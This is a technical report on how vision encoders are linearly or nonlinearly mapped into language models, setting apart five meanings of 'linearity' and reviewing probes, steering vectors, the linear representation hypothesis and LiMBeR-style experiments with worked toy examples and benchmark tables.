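# Linear maps from images into language models, and what they allow linear analysis to conclude

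## How an image becomes tokens in a language model

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. Most open ones have three parts. A *vision encoder* turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each small square (patch) of the image. A *language model*, already trained on text, produces the answer. A *connector* between them is a trained module that maps the encoder's vectors to the width of the language model's word vectors. The connector is small compared with the other two parts and can be a single matrix.

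Because one matrix can do this job, researchers have come to think of an image representation as roughly a text representation in other coordinates, with a linear transformation converting one into the other. If that is right, the linear methods people use to study text models should work on images with little change. How far it is right depends on which part of the model and which of several meanings of "linear" one has in mind.

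### From pixels to patch vectors

Suppose a user gives a language model a photograph of a horse in a field and asks, "What animal is this?" An encoder first turns the photograph into vectors. CLIP ViT-L/14, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, is a common choice. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, this version takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels and has 24 layers, with vectors of width 1,024. The 14 in its name is the side length of each square patch in pixels, so the encoder divides the photograph into 16 × 16 = 256 patches.

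Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The encoder multiplies these by a matrix to get a vector of 1,024 numbers, adds a vector that marks the patch's position, and then updates all the vectors together through 24 layers. It outputs 256 patch vectors of width 1,024. It also processes one vector for the whole image alongside them, which is why some papers count 257. A second version of the encoder takes images of 336 × 336 pixels and outputs 24 × 24 = 576 patch vectors.

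Only the first multiplication is linear in the pixels. Every later layer applies attention, which mixes each patch vector with the others using weights that depend on the vectors, and then a small network with a nonlinear function in the middle. The encoder's output for a pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs is therefore not the average of its outputs for the originals. When researchers call the relation between images and text linear, they mean linear in the encoder's output vectors, not in the image. Attention also gives each patch vector information about other patches, so the vector at the horse's ear may carry information about the field.

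A few models have no image encoder. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes one of them, Fuyu, which feeds raw image patches to the language model through a linear projection. Its input vectors are therefore linear in the pixels, but the language model has to do all the nonlinear processing needed to recognise what is in the image. Fuyu scores well below models of similar size on standard benchmarks.

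### Through the connector and into the language model

The language model has its own width. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, used for their experiments, represents each input word as a vector of 4,096 numbers. (Strictly the units are tokens, which may be pieces of words.) A patch vector of width 1,024 does not fit. The simplest connector makes it fit with

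$$p = Wv + b,$$

where $v$ is the patch vector, $W$ is a matrix of 4,096 × 1,024 trained numbers, $b$ is a fixed vector of 4,096 trained numbers, and $p$ is the resulting *image token*. That comes to about 4.2 million parameters. The connector applies the same $W$ and $b$ to every patch separately, so 256 patch vectors become 256 image tokens. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the widely copied model LLaVA this way, with a single matrix and no $b$ in the formula.

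When a change in the picture shifts a patch vector from $v$ to $v + d$, a linear connector shifts the image token by $W(v+d) + b - (Wv + b) = Wd$, whatever $v$ was. The later analysis of directions relies on this property. If a single displacement $d$ stands for "brown" in the encoder, a single displacement $Wd$ stands for it in the language model's input. The connector's outputs lie in an affine subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions within the 4,096-dimensional input space.

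Next comes concatenation. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, write the full input as $[p_1, \dots, p_{T_v}, e_1, \dots, e_{T_t}]$: first the image tokens, then the embedding vectors of the words in the question. From here on the language model runs the same computation on every position. Each position carries a running vector, the *residual stream*, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back:

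$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + (\text{attention output}) + (\text{small-network output}).$$

Attention moves information between positions, which is how the contents of the horse patches reach the position where the answer will start. In the usual design, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so image tokens placed before the question go through the same states whatever the question is. The language model's layers are as nonlinear as the encoder's, so even where $p$ is an exact linear function of $v$, the state at the same position a few layers later is not.

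The model then multiplies the final state at the last position by its output vocabulary matrix. This gives one score, a *logit*, for each entry in the vocabulary. "Horse" should get a high logit. The model picks a word, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

### Image tokens are soft prompts

The words of the question enter the model as rows of a fixed embedding table. A model with a vocabulary of 32,768 entries has 32,768 such rows, and before an encoder was attached, they were its only input vectors. A connector can output any vector, and in practice its outputs do not match the vectors for words. Merullo and colleagues therefore call them *soft prompts*, meaning vectors in the embedding space that correspond to no discrete token.

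The term "soft prompt" comes from work on text models. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) describes soft prompting as training a few input vectors $\bar P_1, \dots, \bar P_L$, without changing the model's weights, until the model does a given task well. One can try to interpret such a vector by finding the nearest vocabulary word. Ordinary soft prompting uses one fixed set of vectors for each task, whereas a connector computes a new set for each image.

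Training does not force these vectors to resemble word embeddings, even in size. *VPGTrans* (2023), which studies moving a trained image front end from one language model to another, reports that its soft prompt vectors are typically about ten times the length of the average word embedding. Yet in a small model, the words nearest to the middle image tokens named things in the picture. An image token can evidently be far from every word embedding and still point roughly towards the right one.

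### Connectors in current models

The single matrix did not stay the standard for long. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced it with a two-layer network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP):

$$p = W_2\, g(W_1 v + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately, here GELU, which passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The gain from this change alone was modest. In their step-by-step comparison, with a 7-billion-parameter language model, accuracy on the question-answering set GQA went from 46.8 to 47.3, and the score on the perception benchmark MME from 1,323.8 to 1,355.2. Adding training data made a larger difference. For a sense of scale, the connector of *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity,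 goes from width 1,152 up to 4,096 and down to 2,048, with about 13.1 million parameters.

Like a linear map, an MLP converts each patch separately into one token. But with an MLP, the same displacement $d$ can shift the image token differently depending on the starting $v$.

Attention-based connectors, or *resamplers*, also break the link between patches and tokens. In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) train the Q-Former, a module with 188 million parameters that uses 32 vectors called queries. Each query gathers information from all the patch vectors through attention, and a linear layer maps the 32 results, each of width 768, into the language model. The attention weights depend on the image, so no fixed matrix relates a given patch to a given image token. The resampler in *Flamingo* (2022) similarly produces 64 vectors regardless of the number of input features, but the language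 model accesses them through extra attention layers rather than as part of the word sequence.

Compressing image tokens reduces computation, since an image's hundreds of tokens usually outnumber the words in the question. Li, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found in *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters* that, on a fixed computing budget, visual reasoning tasks did best with a larger language model and very few image tokens, sometimes one, while reading text in images needed as many tokens as possible. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit also report the criticism that resamplers tend to lose spatial relations and leave something like an unordered bag of words.

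Their survey tabulates about thirty models that can locate objects in images, and it gives more than two thirds of them an MLP label. That label covers any projection block, so it may include a few single matrices, but the survey also notes that few later models kept the plain linear layer. The single matrix is now used mainly in research, and the open models of 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer MLP that merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one image token. Kimi K2.6 also uses a nonlinear projector that ends in a linear layer.

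Qwen3-VL also takes in the image at more than one point, using a design called DeepStack. Features from intermediate encoder layers pass through their own connectors, and the model adds the results to the residual stream at the image positions after each of its first three layers. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian et al., 2026) lists the same interface in Nvidia's Cosmos3 and a variant in IBM's Granite Vision 4.1, which has seven later entry points, four of them built with Q-Formers.

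To find out which entry points matter, researchers recoloured one object in a photograph, then sent the altered version through some entry points and the original through the rest. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers about the object's colour changed when only the later entry points carried the new colour, against 5% when only the input did. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, 65–74% of answers changed when only the input carried the new colour, and none changed when only the later entry points did. Analysing the input tokens alone would therefore miss little of the colour information in Qwen3-VL, at least on clean photographs, but most of it in the original DeepStack model.

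### Which parts are frozen

To *freeze* part of a model is to hold its weights fixed while training another part. Merullo and colleagues froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only the projection. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, keeping the encoder frozen in both. They first trained only the matrix $W$, on 595,000 image–caption pairs, and then trained $W$ together with the language model, on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. Qwen3-VL's developers also continued training the encoder.

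In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write that most current systems are built by updating the encoder and language model together. They tried the older method at a new scale, training a 50-million-parameter MLP between Kimi K2.6's encoder and GLM-5.2, a frozen text-only model with 743 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images, was 56.8% with the image and 42.3% without. On tasks that require comparing several images, the gain was just 1.8 points, but the training data contained only single images.

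The training recipe determines what an experimenter can infer. If the language model is frozen, its word vectors and layers were shaped by text alone, and it processes image tokens using only what it learned from text. A good caption is then evidence that the encoder's vectors were already organised in a way the language model could use. If the language model was also trained on images, it may have adapted to the connector's output, so a match between image and text directions could result from that training. Tuning the encoder could also produce a match, because the encoder can learn to output vectors that suit the connector.

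Even a frozen CLIP encoder has been exposed to language, because CLIP learned from captions. Merullo and colleagues therefore also tested BEIT, an encoder trained on images alone.

### The linear tools

The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, so (1, 2) · (3, 1) = 3 + 2 = 5. *Cosine similarity* is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for (1, 2) and (10, 20), which point the same way, and 0 for (1, 2) and (−2, 1), which are at right angles. Because it ignores length, it is useful for comparing word vectors with image token vectors that are ten times as long. A *direction* is a vector with its length disregarded. Saying that a model has a direction for "horse" means that states that represent "horse" more strongly lie further along it.

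A *linear map* is multiplication by a matrix, such as $3x$ in one dimension, and it preserves sums and multiples. An *affine map* adds a constant, as in $3x + 2$. The connector $Wv + b$ is affine, but most of the literature calls both kinds linear.

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regressor trained on internal activations. For example, it might label a patch "horse" whenever $w \cdot h + c$ is above zero, with $w$ and $c$ fitted to labelled patches. On the tokens that a linear connector passes to the language model, such a probe computes $w \cdot p = (W^\top w) \cdot v + w \cdot b$. This is also a linear probe on the encoder's vectors, so its success is evidence about the encoder and not about the language model.

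A *steering vector* is a vector added to a model's activations to shift its output towards a concept. For example, one could take the model's average activations on sentences about horses, subtract its average activations on sentences about cows, and add the resulting vector while the model describes a cow. If the model starts describing a horse instead, the vector has a causal effect on the output, which a probe cannot establish.

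A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, from a list of thousands. The activation at one patch might be written as 4 × "brown" + 7 × "animal". The sum is linear, but a nonlinear step selects the features. The feature names are a researcher's interpretation of what activates each one.

The *logit lens* applies the output vocabulary matrix directly to an intermediate state, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the highest-scoring words. If "horse" tops the list at a horse patch in layer 20, that state already points towards the word. Krojer and colleagues compare it with a simpler method, the *embedding lens*, which ranks words by the cosine similarity between a state and the model's input word vectors. They describe both as unsupervised probes, since they use the model's own vocabulary matrices instead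 of a trained classifier. Both return only single vocabulary entries, so a patch whose content takes a phrase to describe may look meaningless under either method.

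## Five different claims called linearity

Calling the relation between images and text "linear" can mean any of five claims. They concern different vectors, at different places in the model, and each needs its own test. The term is also ambiguous in research on text models. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that "linear representation" is a family of claims, and that two researchers who seem to be testing the same claim may be testing different ones.

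As before, $v$ is the patch vector, $p$ is the image token and $h^{(\ell)}$ is the state after layer $\ell$. The vector $t$ represents a piece of text.

### The definitions

*Linear sufficiency* is the claim that a linear connector between frozen models is enough for the language model to use the image:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(y \mid Wv_1+b,\ \dots,\ Wv_T+b,\ \text{question})\big] \le \tau.$$

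The bracket is the usual training loss, which is small when the model gives the correct answer $y$ a high probability. The researcher has to choose the standard $\tau$, for instance the loss of a system whose encoder and language model were also trained. Merullo and colleagues propose a stronger hypothesis, that the concepts in the two models are "equivalent, up to a linear transformation". But the loss depends only on the model's answers. It doesn't compare the image with any text representation, and there are dozens of nonlinear layers between $p$ and $y$.

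*Linear predictability* is the claim that a fitted linear map predicts the text vector belonging to an image vector, such as the embedding of its caption:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Mv + c - t\rVert^2 \le \varepsilon\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert t-\bar t\,\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar t$ is the average text vector. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the map accounts for 90% of the variance. Here no language model answers anything. The test needs image–caption pairs that played no part in the fitting, because a wide enough matrix can fit a small set of pairs perfectly even if they are random.

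*Layer-to-layer linearity* is the claim that token states at one layer are nearly a linear function of those at the layer before. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, stack the states of many tokens into matrices $X$ (one layer) and $Y$ (the next), subtract the mean, divide each matrix by its overall size to get $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, and compute

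$$\text{score} = 1-\min_A \lVert \tilde X A-\tilde Y\rVert^2 .$$

A score of 1 means that one matrix $A$ converts every token's state exactly.

*Linear readability* is the claim that a linear classifier can read a concept in the image from the image tokens. For a yes-or-no concept, there must be a $w$ and a $c$ such that

$$P\big(w\cdot h^{(\ell)}+c>0 \ \text{ exactly when the concept is present}\big)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon .$$

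Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a specified model, layer, concept and set of data. Their best example comes from a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes classified discs as black or white with 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", according to whose move it was, accuracy rose to 99%.

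*Shared directions* is the claim that the same direction stands for the same concept in text tokens and in image tokens. Let $r_{\text{text}}$ be the mean state of text tokens that express the concept minus the mean state of those that do not, and define $r_{\text{image}}$ the same way on image tokens. The claim is then

$$r_{\text{image}}=\alpha\, r_{\text{text}},\qquad \alpha>0,$$

or, in real data, a cosine similarity close to 1.

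### A map that keeps "red" readable but moves its direction

Take an encoder with two outputs: $r$, which is 1 for a red object and 0 for a blue one, and $s$, which is 1 for a bright photograph and 0 for a dark one. The language model has three input dimensions. Its embedding for the word "red" is (1, 0, 0) and its embedding for "blue" is (0, 0, 0), so the text direction for "red" is the first axis. Now suppose the connector is

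$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=0,\qquad\text{so that}\quad p=(s,\ r,\ s).$$

| Photograph | $v=(r,s)$ | $p$ | Second coordinate | First coordinate (text "red") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, red object | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Bright, red object | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Dark, blue object | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Bright, blue object | (0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

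A probe on the second coordinate identifies every red object, so linear readability holds. The mean image token is (0.5, 1, 0.5) for red objects and (0.5, 0, 0.5) for blue ones. Their difference, (0, 1, 0), is perpendicular to the text direction. A researcher who used the text direction as a probe on image tokens would measure brightness instead of color and classify two of the four photographs correctly.

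*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, a successor of LLaVA with a two-layer MLP connector. A linear probe could read an image's object class from the image tokens, but steering vectors built from the class names worked no better on those tokens than random vectors.

### None of the five follows from the others

In the toy example, only the claim of shared directions is false. If the later layers of the toy model compute $p_1+p_2-p_3$, the result is $s+r-s=r$ on every photograph and 1 on the word "red", so the model answers correctly for both kinds of input. Each of the other claims can also be false while the rest are true.

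A linear connector may not be sufficient even when a linear map predicts the caption vectors well. Suppose colour accounts for 99% of the variance in those vectors and the number of objects for 1%. A map that gets only colour right predicts the vectors very well, and "red" can be readable and have a shared direction. But if the encoder represents the number of objects in a form that the language model cannot use after any linear map, no linear connector will let the model answer "how many?".

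Predictability fails if half the variance in the caption vectors comes from the writer's wording, which the image does not determine. A fitted map then explains at most half the variance, however well the model answers questions. Layer-to-layer linearity fails if one layer squares a coordinate unrelated to colour and writes a large result into dimensions that no later layer uses.

A shared direction does not guarantee linear readability. Suppose that along the shared axis half of the red image tokens lie at −2 and half at 4, while all other tokens lie at 0. The means differ by 1 in the right direction, so the direction is shared. But even the best single threshold misclassifies every red token at −2, giving 75% accuracy if half of all tokens are red. The language model can still answer correctly, because a few nonlinear units can measure distance from zero.

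These examples rely on the definitions allowing inexact prediction. If a linear map predicted the input embeddings of a good caption exactly, one could use it as the connector, and sufficiency would follow.

### What an exactly linear connector guarantees

With $p=Wv+b$, three facts hold at the input of the language model whatever the training data were.

A linear probe $w$ on image tokens is, up to a constant, the probe $W^\top w$ on the encoder's vectors. In the toy example, $w=(0,1,0)$ becomes $(1,0)$, which reads $r$ directly.

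In the reverse direction, if $W$ has full rank, every encoder probe has infinitely many counterparts on the image tokens. For a 1,024-wide encoder and a 4,096-wide language model, there are 3,072 independent vectors $n$ with $W^\top n=0$. Adding any of them to $w$ leaves the differences between the probe's outputs on image tokens unchanged, but can completely change its outputs on text tokens. In the toy example $n=(1,0,-1)$, so $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,-1)$ are the same probe on images, but on the word "red" the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Fitting a probe with the usual penalty on large weights would select the first. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that no linear probe can read "red" in both images and text.

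The constant $b$ drops out of a difference between class means, so $\bar p_{A}-\bar p_{B}=W(\bar v_{A}-\bar v_{B})$ exactly. A constant offset between image tokens and text tokens therefore does not affect steering vectors computed as mean differences, but it may affect a probe with a fixed threshold. Multiplying by $W$ can change angles, however. In the toy encoder, it reduces the cosine similarity between the displacements (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 0.71 to 0.58.

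A mean difference is mapped forwards through $W$, while a probe is mapped backwards through $W^\top$. Yao and colleagues make this point for invertible maps: a displacement and a probe are different mathematical objects, though both are stored as a row of $d$ numbers. Comparing the two by cosine, or adding a probe's weights to a model's activations as if they were a steering vector, requires an extra assumption about how to measure angles or lengths, which papers seldom state.

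The third fact, the limit on dimensions, holds because every $p-b$ is a weighted sum of the columns of $W$. BEIT-Large, one of the encoders that Merullo and colleagues attached to GPT-J, has width 1,024, so $W$ has 1,024 columns and its outputs span at most 1,024 dimensions. The 196 tokens of a single image lie in an affine subspace of at most 195 dimensions.

This limits how closely image and text directions can match. Any image displacement has the form $Wd$, so it lies in the span of the columns of $W$. A text direction chosen at random would have about 1,024/4,096 of its squared length in that span, so its cosine similarity with any image displacement could be at most about $\sqrt{1/4}=0.5$. For the 3,072-wide CLIP encoder that Merullo and colleagues also used, the limit is about 0.87. Training can raise the limit for the text directions that matter by placing the columns of $W$ near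 them. Still, with a 1,024-wide encoder, a cosine of 0.4 is not necessarily a poor match.

### What survives inside the language model

None of these guarantees is exact after the first layer, because what each layer adds to the residual stream depends on $p$ nonlinearly.

Most language models normalise the state before attention and again before the small network, and this step is nonlinear. The common version divides the state by its own length and then rescales each coordinate. Without the rescaling, a token at (3, 4), which has length 5, normalises to (0.60, 0.80). Adding the displacement (3, 0) before normalising gives (0.83, 0.55) instead, a shift of length 0.34. For a token ten times as long, (30, 40), the same displacement moves the normalised token from (0.60, 0.80) to (0.64, 0.77), a shift of length 0.05. The same steering vector therefore has about a seventh of the effect on the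 longer token. This matters for image tokens, which *VPGTrans* found can be about ten times as long as word embeddings. Normalisation affects classification less. Dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign of $w\cdot x$, so a probe with its threshold at zero gives the same answer before and after, though a probe with any other threshold may not.

Attention is nonlinear because its weights depend on the tokens. Suppose a later position attends to two image tokens with equal scores, giving each a weight of 0.5. A displacement that raises the first token's score by 2 raises its weight to 0.88. Adding the same displacement again raises it only to 0.98. If the weights were held fixed, the attention output would be linear in the normalised tokens.

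In the small network, how much a displacement changes a unit's output depends on the starting input. For a unit that outputs $\max(0,x)$, adding 2 changes the output by 0 if the input is −3, by 1 if it is −1, and by 2 if it is 1.

The residual stream explains much of why Razzhigaev and colleagues report scores of around 0.99 for successive layers in text models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama. Suppose a layer adds an update that is a tenth of the state's length and has no linear relation to the state. The best $A$ is then the identity, the unexplained share is $0.01/1.01$, and the score is 0.99. If the previous state were subtracted from the output, the score would be 0. Across 32 such layers with mutually unrelated updates, the score from first to last would fall to $1/1.01^{32}\approx 0.73$. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that each layer's contribution was small and that linearity dropped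 considerably once they subtracted the previous state. They also found that a few tokens in some layers of OPT-1.3B had much larger errors than the rest, and suggest that these rare cases strongly influence the model's behaviour.

*MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applied the score separately to text and image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT and in OmniFusion, a model with an attention-based connector. Both kinds of token scored as almost perfectly linear, though the score for LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens declined slightly over the layers. The text result is weak evidence because it used only 1,563 vectors of width 4,096, and a matrix can generally fit any target exactly when there are fewer vectors than dimensions. The image result is a better test because, with 21,964 vectors, random targets would score only about 0.19. The paper also reports high scores with the residual part removed,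 but its formula does not rescale the remaining difference to unit size, so a small update scores close to 1 even when $A$ is zero.

Krojer and colleagues provide a more useful measurement for this purpose by comparing each token's state with its own input vector. The cosine similarity often fell below 0.4 by layer 4 for text tokens, but often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers for image tokens. A claim about $p$ that holds at the input may therefore stay roughly true through more layers at image positions than at text positions. But at a cosine of 0.8, 36% of the state's squared length is orthogonal to the input vector. A large component common to all image tokens would also keep the cosine high even if the differences between them changed greatly.

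### Connectors with a nonlinear step

For an MLP connector, $f(v)=W_2\,g(W_1v+b_1)+b_2$, no single matrix is exact. Near any particular $v$ there is still a good one:

$$f(v+d)\approx f(v)+J(v)\,d,\qquad J(v)=W_2\ \mathrm{diag}\big(g'(W_1v+b_1)\big)\,W_1 .$$

$J(v)$ is the *Jacobian*, the table of how fast each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. The middle factor holds the slope of every hidden unit at its current input. For a small displacement $d$, the error shrinks with the square of the length of $d$.

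$J$ changes with $v$. GELU has a slope of about 1 at an input of 3 and about 0 at −3. If a displacement raises a unit's input by 1, the unit's output rises by 1.00 when the input starts at 3 and falls by 0.04 when it starts at −3. Two photographs that put the unit on opposite sides of zero therefore need different matrices, and a direction for "brown" estimated on one may have a different effect on the other.

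One matrix can work for all inputs if the slopes barely vary over the images of interest. This happens when each hidden unit stays well above zero or well below it, or when the images are so alike that their patch vectors occupy a small region. Otherwise, one can fit the best single matrix by least squares, and this matrix equals the average Jacobian if $v$ is normally distributed. For a single GELU unit whose input is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 1, a straight line captures 72% of the variance in the output. The figure for a whole connector has to be measured. It could be higher or lower, because $W_2$ mixes thousands of units whose errors may cancel or add up.

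Resamplers have Jacobians too, but each output token depends on every patch. With 256 patch vectors of width 1,024, the Jacobian for one token has 4,096 rows and 262,144 columns.

Earlier work on text models also found that one matrix can work for some content but not for other content. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes attempts to map a subject's state to an object's state with a fixed $Wh+b$, for example from a country to its capital. Hernandez and colleagues found that this worked for countries and capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although the model could produce both sets of facts. Merullo later studied GPT-J and OLMo and found the linear relations where subject and object often appeared together in the training text.

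### The linear representation hypothesis

So far this report has assumed that a "concept" is a direction. This assumption is called the *linear representation hypothesis*, and Lee and colleagues count 612 papers that used the term up to December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Even for word vectors, the pattern held unevenly. One set, GloVe, solved 75% of analogies in an early test and under 30% in a larger one.

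The survey separates a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, in which they represent at least some that way. Counterexamples can refute the strong version, but almost nothing can refute the weak one, since a defender can always reply that the feature in the counterexample is not one of those represented as directions.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, identify three readings of the linear representation hypothesis: the differences between all pairs such as "king"/"queen" lie along one line (subspace), a linear probe can measure the concept (measurement), and adding a vector changes the concept without changing others (intervention). They prove links between these readings for the last step of a language model, where the probability of word $y$ is proportional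 to $\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$, with $\lambda(x)$ the model's final state and $\gamma(y)$ the word's output vector. If the two output vectors in every such word pair differ along the same line, that line works as a probe on $\lambda$. If the final states for suitable pairs of contexts differ along one line, which need not be the same as the first, adding a vector along it steers the output.

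By the same formula, replacing every $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible $A$, leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change the angles between concept directions. This is a problem for cosine similarity, because training on probabilities alone cannot determine which directions are perpendicular. Park and colleagues propose measuring angles so that concepts which can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. Measured that way, the probe line and the steering line do coincide. Claiming that two directions are parallel is safer than claiming that they are perpendicular, because no invertible $A$ can make two different lines into one. In the toy example, the directions would still not be shared after any change of coordinates, but their cosine might no longer be exactly 0.

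Lee and colleagues point out that these theorems cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. The theorems apply even less directly to images, because the model's answer is computed from the last position in the sequence, not from the image positions.

A second way to state the hypothesis treats a state as a sum. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write

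$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,a_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $a_i$ its representation vector. They call this *linear representation* and distinguish it from *linear accessibility*, which requires a probe vector $b_i$ for each feature with $b_i\cdot h\approx z_i$. Suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" is (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) then reads "cat" perfectly and (0, 1) reads "happy" perfectly, although neither probe points the same way as the feature it reads. What a probe needs is to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' representation vectors.

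Linear accessibility also requires more width. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover them from a width of order $k\log(m/k)$, but a linear decoder needs a width of at least order $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the width needed in the first case and, for large $k$, nearly quadruples it in the second. An image token for a crowded patch could be an exact sum of feature directions, and linear probes could still fail to recover the features.

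Sparse autoencoders rely on both properties, and on there being one correct list of features to find. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which such a list exists. If feature strengths are non-negative, at most $K$ features are active at once, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then any other efficient dictionary must use at least $2K$ features for some inputs.

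A direction is a natural way to represent a binary contrast such as male/female, but many visual concepts have no natural opposite. Park et al.'s *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* extends the theory by representing features such as "is an animal" as vectors, and categories as polytopes (solids with flat faces) whose corners are the members.

Some features do not fit on a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature *irreducible* if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. They looked for such features by grouping the learned directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and inspecting the states that each group reconstructs.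 In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use these circles to work out, for instance, which day comes a given number of days after another. The survey also lists spirals for numbers and, in the image encoder DINOv2, handwritten digits represented by closeness to a central point.

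Engels and colleagues still regard the circles as linear in one sense, because each lies in a plane, but only some linear tools work on them. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. A probe for Monday works, because Monday's first coordinate is 1 and the next highest is about 0.62. A single "day" direction does not work, because Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate. Steering with a fixed vector also fails. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday, (−0.38, 0.78), to Thursday gives a point well outside the circle that is still nearer to Thursday than to any other day. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation, which is a linear map but not the addition of a fixed vector. A linear connector of full rank would turn the circle into an ellipse in some plane of the language model's input space, and a probe for Monday would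 still work there, though steering from Monday to Tuesday would still not carry over to the other days.

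## Experiments in which a linear connector is enough

### LiMBeR and its forerunners

Researchers began to claim in 2022 that a linear connector is enough, but they had attached image encoders to fixed language models before that. In 2021 Tsimpoukelli and colleagues built Frozen, which keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains an image encoder on captions to output vectors that the language model can use. MAGMA, which Eichenberg and colleagues built in the same year, also tunes the encoder and adds small trained modules inside the language model. Both models could describe images, but training had changed their encoders, so their success did not show how well the encoder and language model had matched before training.

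Merullo and colleagues trained only a single linear projection, a method they call LiMBeR ("linearly mapping between representation spaces"). The language model was GPT-J, and the training data were Conceptual Captions, about three million web images with captions. Training took 15,000 steps with 2,048 captions each, or about ten passes through the data. The loss depended only on the probability GPT-J assigned to the words of the caption, so the gradient used to adjust the projection passed back through all of GPT-J's layers.

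The three encoders differ in how much language went into their training. CLIP, in a convolutional version that outputs 144 vectors, was trained on full captions. NF-ResNet50, which supplies only 2 image tokens, was trained to sort images into ImageNet's thousand categories, using category labels but no sentences. BEIT-Large, which outputs 196 vectors, was trained to predict hidden parts of images, without labels. For comparison, Merullo and colleagues also tested encoders with random weights, a BEIT trained further on image classification, their own version of MAGMA with the same CLIP encoder, and GPT-J without any image.

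| Image input to GPT-J | COCO captions (CIDEr-D) | Visual questions, 4 examples (%) | Animals named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 40.3 | 59 |
| BEIT + classification training | 51.0 | – | – |
| NF-ResNet50 | 36.2 | 39.2 | 43 |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 31.7 | 13 |
| Random NF-ResNet50 | 4.8 | 37.4 | 0.4 |
| Random BEIT | 5.2 | – | – |
| MAGMA (CLIP, jointly tuned) | 47.5 | 41.5 | – |
| No image | – | 37.0 | – |

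CIDEr-D scores a caption by the word sequences it shares with human-written captions of the same image, giving more weight to informative words. On this measure, frozen CLIP with one matrix beat the jointly tuned MAGMA. NF-ResNet50 also did slightly better frozen (36.2) than tuned (35.3). Tuning added little in these comparisons, but it might add more with other data or settings. The released version of MAGMA scored 52.1 on the same captions, and its developers reported 43.8% on the visual questions, compared with 40.3% for the linear model.

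### What the average score hides

GPT-J answers 37.0% of the visual questions correctly without an image, because many have a likely answer. Frozen CLIP raises this by only 3.3 points, which seems small for a model that captions so well. The breakdown by question type mostly explains why the gain is so small.

| Question begins with | No image | BEIT | NF-ResNet50 | CLIP | MAGMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
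| "what animal is" | 10.2 | 16.8 | 28.6 | 63.6 | 56.1 |
| "what sport is" | 22.0 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 67.6 | 63.4 |
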